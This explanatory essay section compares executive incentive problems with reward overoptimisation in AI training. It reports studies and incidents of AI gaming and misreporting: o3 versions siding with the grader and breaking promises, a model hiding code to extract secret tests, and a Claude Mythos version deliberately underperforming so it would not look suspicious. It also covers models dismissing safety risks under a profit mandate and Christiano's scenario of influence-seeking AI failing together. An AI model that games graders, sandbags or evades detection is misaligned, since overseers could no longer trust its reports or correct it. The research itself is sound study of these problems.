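### Measuring the rise and fall of true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurement of how true reward changes as training optimises harder for a proxy. The team, at OpenAI, used language models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

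One of their methods was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger *n* means harder optimisation. They measured how far this moves the answers from the original policy by

*d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

The expression under the root is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold reward, counted from where the policy started, followed

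gold reward = *d*(α − β*d*)

The gold reward rises at first, peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then falls. For example, if α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, the peak is at *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 would give a gold reward about a third lower, although the small reward model would score the chosen answer higher.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a similar formula, *d*(α − β log *d*), fitted better. Larger reward models and more data both raised the gold reward. A penalty for moving away from the original policy worked no better than stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

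Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the α part of the formula to the regressional variant of Goodhart's law and the β part mostly to the extremal variant. In the extremal case, for example, a reward model learns to favour length because longer answers are usually better in its training data, and strong optimisation then produces answers far longer than any it learned from. The researchers thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

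The surplus in the research-and-selling example, *b*(8 − 8.5*b*), has the same form as the best-of-*n* formula, but the two curves turn down for different reasons. The surplus falls because of the cost of effort, even though the company's value keeps rising. The best-of-*n* formula doesn't include that cost, and its curve falls because the answers get worse. The pay curve also follows from the model's assumptions, whereas Gao and colleagues found theirs by fitting data. The resemblance is therefore no evidence that the two problems share a mechanism.

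The same pattern appears in some newer training methods that skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with OpenAI's GPT-4 judging quality. The problem evidently persists without an explicit proxy because the comparisons are still a limited sample of what people want.

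Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much more data helps. They used a far larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Optimising harder than log *M* therefore brings no further gain and risks a loss. On this formula, 500 times as much data raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

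The experiments clearly support such diminishing returns. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, while a straight line explained 57%. The exact curve is less certain, since log *M* without the square root explained 99.0%. Both studies also use a model in place of people and leave out any gap between the answers people prefer in a quick comparison and the answers that would serve them best, so the real losses could be larger.

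### Whether a model pursues its grader's approval

A policy that scores well may have learned to do what its developers want, or it may have learned to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two are hard to tell apart because they behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. A board has the same difficulty telling whether a CEO protects research because she values it or because it counts toward her bonus.

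*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. It calls a model reward-seeking if the model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model can reward hack without being reward-seeking, for example if it always skips difficult tests out of habit, with no concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well if its grader is good.

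Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The difference in how often the two copies used a given style shows whether the model favors the grader's preference or the users'. This conflict matters because a model trained only on the grader's preference may treat it as the users' preference too.

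The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies this to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. Each version needed 36 separately trained copies to cover three coding styles and every pairing of grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

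The team then tested conflicts between honesty and finishing a task. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
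| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing didn't make it less honest. It became much more honest when it believed honesty would score well. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report to regulators, produced similar results.

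Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in one based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already judged that the Kimi model learned to cheat less thoroughly, which gives some reason to trust the measure.

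As a further check, the team trained three models: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still scored as slightly favoring the grader, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way.

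The evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. If they found no reward-seeking in a new model, they couldn't tell whether the model had none or the documents had failed.

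Højmark and colleagues collect several other signs of the same tendency in newer models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions to extract information about secret tests. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, found signs that the model was aware of a grader that neither the task nor its written reasoning mentioned. Anthropic also found that a version of Claude Mythos had gained access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

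## Where the comparison between executives and AI systems holds and fails

The version of Claude Mythos that held back to avoid suspicion resembles a CEO who beats her bonus target only slightly, so that the board has less reason to raise the target. Lawyers, economists and computer scientists have noticed many such parallels but draw different lessons from them.

### What people infer from the comparison

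In 2018, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared reward functions with incomplete contracts, which usually work between people because law and custom supply the missing terms. A contract that pays a CEO for profit, for example, doesn't have to forbid burgling a competitor's office. A reward function has no such support, so they want researchers to build AI that can fill the gaps as people do. Today's language models go some way toward this, since they learn from human writing what an employer would normally want. But that knowledge doesn't guarantee good behavior, since even a CEO who cuts good research to meet a target usually knows that her shareholders wouldn't want it.

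Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, calls AI alignment "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance", because neither investors nor programmers can write a rule for every situation. He wrote soon after OpenAI's board had removed its CEO, Sam Altman, and quickly reinstated him. Investors had no formal say, but Microsoft could hire Altman and key staff. When a contract doesn't cover a situation, corporate governance gives someone the right to decide what to do. According to Matteo Gatti's 2024 review for Jotwell, Tallarita doubts that this right is much use if nobody can switch the AI off, and he wants legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation. The OpenAI episode supports this only indirectly, because the board lost control of a person with another job offer, not an AI system.

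In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Kolt (2026) adds to the comparison the law of agency, which requires a human agent to be loyal and to tell the principal important facts. He imagines a user who asks an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website from a $100,000 investment, without saying which methods are acceptable. Kolt finds agency law and economics useful for identifying what can go wrong. But he doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on systems that act fast, at great scale and for reasons people can't interpret. He wants rules that make AI agents' activities visible and hold someone liable for the harm they cause.

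### Preferences that training forms

Pay only gives an executive a reason to act differently, while training can change what the agent cares about.

The research-and-selling example shows how much this could be worth. Suppose an agent gives weight λ to the measure and 1 − λ to long-run value. It then chooses *r* = 4 − 3λ and *s* = 1 + 3λ, and

surplus = 8.5 − 9λ²

An agent that cares equally about both produces a surplus of 6.25, while a CEO who cares only about her pay and effort produces 1.88 under the best contract that pays only on profit. Even partly succeeding at giving an AI system the right goal could therefore do more good than carefully tuning a bad measure.

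Training can also push λ the wrong way, as it seems to have done with o3. If a board drops profit from a CEO's contract, she immediately loses that reason to cut research, but a system trained on a bad reward can keep its habits after training ends. So this difference helps only if training instils the goal rather than the measure, and getting that wrong does lasting damage.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that people bring their own values to a job, whereas an AI system has only the objectives that people programmed. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) describes AI as obeying instructions "too well". Both descriptions suit a simple optimiser better than a modern language model, whose developers program the reward but find out only afterwards what behaviour it has produced.

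### Effort, risk and punishment

An AI system doesn't tire as an executive does, and this makes proxy failure worse. Each extra hour of year-end selling tires an executive more than the last, so a weak incentive distorts her work only a little. An AI system's thousandth attempt uses about as much computing power as its first, so the system is closer to Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, who spent all his time on speed for any bonus, however small. Developers can stop training early or penalise large changes, but they have to guess at what point pursuing the target starts to do damage.

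An AI system also doesn't need extra pay for bearing luck, as an executive does, so developers can use noisy or all-or-nothing rewards without paying for that risk. But a board's concern about the risk also keeps an executive's incentives weak, which limits distortion, and developers don't have that reason to keep incentives weak.

Executives can lose their reputation, job or freedom for things their contracts never mention. That risk didn't stop thousands of Wells Fargo employees from opening unauthorized accounts, but it presumably stopped others. An AI system in training is penalized for cheating only if developers detect it and lower the score. Suppose a system gets one point for passing a test and nothing if it fails or is caught cheating. Honest work passes 60% of the time. A crude cheat always passes but is caught 10% of the time, while a subtle cheat passes 80% of the time and is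 caught 1% of the time. On average, the crude cheat earns 0.9 points and the subtle one about 0.79, compared with 0.6 for honest work.

| | Average reward, no penalty | Average reward, penalty of 5 points if caught |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Crude cheat | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Subtle cheat | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The penalty makes the subtle cheat the best choice, much as voluntary clawbacks seem to have led companies to switch from manipulating accruals to cutting spending. Unlike courts, developers can set any penalty they like. A 20-point penalty would give honest work the highest expected score. But if the detector also flagged one honest solution in 200, that score would fall to about 0.50, below the subtle cheat's 0.59. On balance, proxy failure is worse without the outside threats that executives face, because developers have to recreate each threat and can do it badly.

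### Graders that learn

Investors learn from experience, so a trick that fools them this year may not work next year. They also have money at stake, and short sellers can profit from exposing false claims. A reward model stays the same until developers retrain it, so it can keep rewarding the same trick, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

Learning to expect inflated results doesn't necessarily remove the temptation to inflate them, though. In Stein's model, investors subtract the inflation they expect from everyone's earnings, and managers still inflate. AI training compares the scores of different answers, so subtracting five points from every answer likewise changes nothing. The grader has to change which answers score higher. Developers can do this by showing people the system's latest answers and retraining the reward model on their choices. If people no longer favour padded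 answers, padding will no longer raise the score.

Proxy failure gets worse the longer an AI system trains against a fixed grader. Retraining the grader frequently narrows the gap between it and investors. Investors are also imperfect graders, as their reaction to the new accounting rule for options showed.

### Copies, tests and rare failures

A board sees its CEO make each decision only once and can't find out what she would have done under another contract, so economists had to rely on vesting dates and a change in accounting rules. Developers can copy an AI system, change one thing and compare the versions, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. Developers can also read a model's written reasoning and examine its internal activity.

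Repeated testing is AI developers' biggest advantage, and it should make many proxy failures easier to find and fix. If a system cheats on 1% of tasks, 500 test runs have a 99% chance of catching it. But if it does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, 500 runs have only a 0.5% chance of showing it, and a million uses would produce about ten disasters. A popular model's bad behavior also appears wherever people use it, so the harm isn't limited to one company, as it is with a dishonest CEO.

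Testing also fails if the system can tell a test from real use, or if people can't judge the results. Kolt points out that goals that are hard to turn into a measure beforehand are usually hard to check afterwards. For example, if nobody can tell whether a research plan is good, running the system a thousand times won't show whether it writes good plans.

### Do smarter agents serve their principals worse?

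In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes how AI could cause a disaster even without a sudden revolt. In his scenario, AI makes easily measured goals much easier to achieve than others, so police forces lower reported crime instead of preventing crime, and companies raise profit by manipulating customers and regulators. People fix the measures for a while, until the system becomes too complex to understand. Training may also produce systems that seek influence for its own sake and score well because good scores bring influence. Many such systems could then fail or rebel together.

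The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that the large literature on principals and agents doesn't support such fears. When a principal can't see everything an agent knows and does, the agent can earn agency rents, which are earnings above what the job would otherwise pay. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet they predict modest rents and losses. Hanson expects both to grow roughly in line with the work that agents do. He argues that a twelve-year-old monarch isn't obviously worse off with cleverer ministers.

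The research-and-selling example supports him in one case but not in another. The board in the table has set *b* at 0.47, the best value for the original two tasks.

| Change in the agent's abilities | Surplus |
|---|---|
| None | 1.88 |
| The same tasks take half the effort | 3.76 |
| The agent finds a trick that adds 4 to profit and destroys 2 of value per unit, and the board doesn't notice | −3.65 |
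| The board notices the trick and stops paying on profit | 0 |

When an agent can do the same work more easily, the surplus and the shortfall from the first best both double, as Hanson expects, but an agent who discovers new actions can leave the principal worse off than before. Hanson may be right that smarter agents aren't worse, other things equal. But greater ability probably also gives an agent more to hide, and he agrees that having more to hide makes agency problems harder.

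*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) found that most principal-agent models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. Such models can't show that unforeseen disasters are unlikely, because their assumptions exclude those disasters. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The models also usually assume that courts can enforce contracts. Small changes in the models' assumptions can reverse their conclusions.

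Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous agency rents, and he said no. AI systems could grow rich and influential on ordinary rents while people grew richer too, and the disaster would come later if AI systems and people fought. A theory of how much an agent can extract from a job can't predict what the agent will do with the proceeds. Carlier and Davidson conclude that the literature provides little evidence for or against either kind of disaster, though new models could help estimate the rents. Rents should rise with task complexity and fall with competition between easily copied systems.

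That seems right to me in theory, but experience gives some support to Hanson's side. Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlier and Davidson quote, notes that people have relied on more and more proxies since the industrial revolution, and pursued them harder, while life has mostly improved. Terry estimates that earnings pressure lowers growth by 0.047 percentage points a year, which is small enough to fit that record. But the record comes from agents about as clever as their principals and subject to the same laws, so it can't settle what happens when agents are much cleverer.

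### Language models with a profit mandate

Eric So of MIT tested what happens when a company gives an AI system the goal it might give an executive. For *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), he had eight language models, each from a different developer, act as a financial assistant at a fictional cleaning-products company. Each model read one document containing an ambiguous warning. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that four was still below the threshold for telling the board.

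Some prompts also told the model that its primary objective was to maximise profitability, and that it should avoid both escalating routine matters and missing serious ones. Across 3,600 trials, which included a second wording of the mandate, this instruction raised the share of judgements that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points. The share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%.

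The models acknowledged the danger in more than 99% of their written reasoning, with or without the mandate. But with the mandate, the share that used financial arguments to dismiss the danger rose from 24% to 36%. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted AI that could fill the gaps in its instructions, and these models evidently understood the gap but often filled it in favour of profit.

The effect barely appeared in models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, while OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini each shifted by more than 15 points. All eight models escalated when the danger was obvious. In a small follow-up, letting o4-mini reason for longer cut its shift from about 20 points to 3. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested. One of So's five statistical checks, which allowed for the small number of models, fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.060).

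So argues that this is an alignment failure rather than obedience, because an equally forceful instruction to put safety first produced no shift. That argument is weaker than it seems, because the company policies in every prompt already required the models to report worrying safety trends, so a safety instruction may have added little. An instruction to pursue both profit and safety raised dismissals by 6.4 points, nearly as much as an instruction to pursue profit alone, which suggests that business language in general may matter as much as the profit goal. The documents were also deliberately ambiguous, so a dismissal wasn't necessarily a mistake.

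The experiment also tested a bad instruction, not a bad training reward. It changed only a paragraph that the models read. The corporate counterpart is a memo from the board that mentions only profit, with no bonus attached. The company can fix the wording by deleting a sentence, whereas usually only the developer can undo a bad training reward. But all eight models read the same instruction, so the differences between them must come from how their developers built and trained them, which suggests that good training can protect a company from its own careless wording.

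### When market prices discipline AI agents

Competition may restrain executives. Ladika and Sautner found that CEOs whose options vested early cut investment only in industries with little competition. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether markets could also restrain AI agents. In his model, each company's AI agent divides computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without delivering working software. The agent's objective includes both the company's profit and the agent's own score on the unauthorised task.

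If agents everywhere divert capacity from useful work, workers have less useful AI to work with, so companies want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so the agents return to it. Suppose a 1% increase in labour raises output by 0.6% and a 1% increase in useful AI work raises it by 0.3%. If useful AI work halves across the economy, the profit from one more unit of it rises by 62%, compared with only 19% if wages stayed the same.

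Diversion also raises the risk of a shared loss that destroys part of every company's income but doesn't affect the agents' test scores. If such a loss would destroy half of all income, and its probability rises from 10% to 40%, the share of income that companies expect to keep falls from 95% to 80%. Useful work then becomes less attractive to the agents, so they divert more. The economy can end up with low or high diversion, depending on what the agents expect.

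Price discipline works here only because the agents already care about profit. An agent that valued only its test score would ignore wages and divert everything. Markets can therefore only strengthen a goal that is already partly correct.

In an extended version of the model, companies can also pay to check their agents' work. If they all check more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the benefit. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can still leave people better off, but a single company has too little reason to shift its own spending, because the lower risk mostly benefits others.

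Pinter has no data on how much capacity real agents divert, so he asked leading AI models for plausible numbers. Their central estimates implied low diversion and little extra danger from the common risk. This is weak evidence because the models were estimating the misbehaviour of systems like themselves. PwC's survey of executives about buybacks has much the same weakness.
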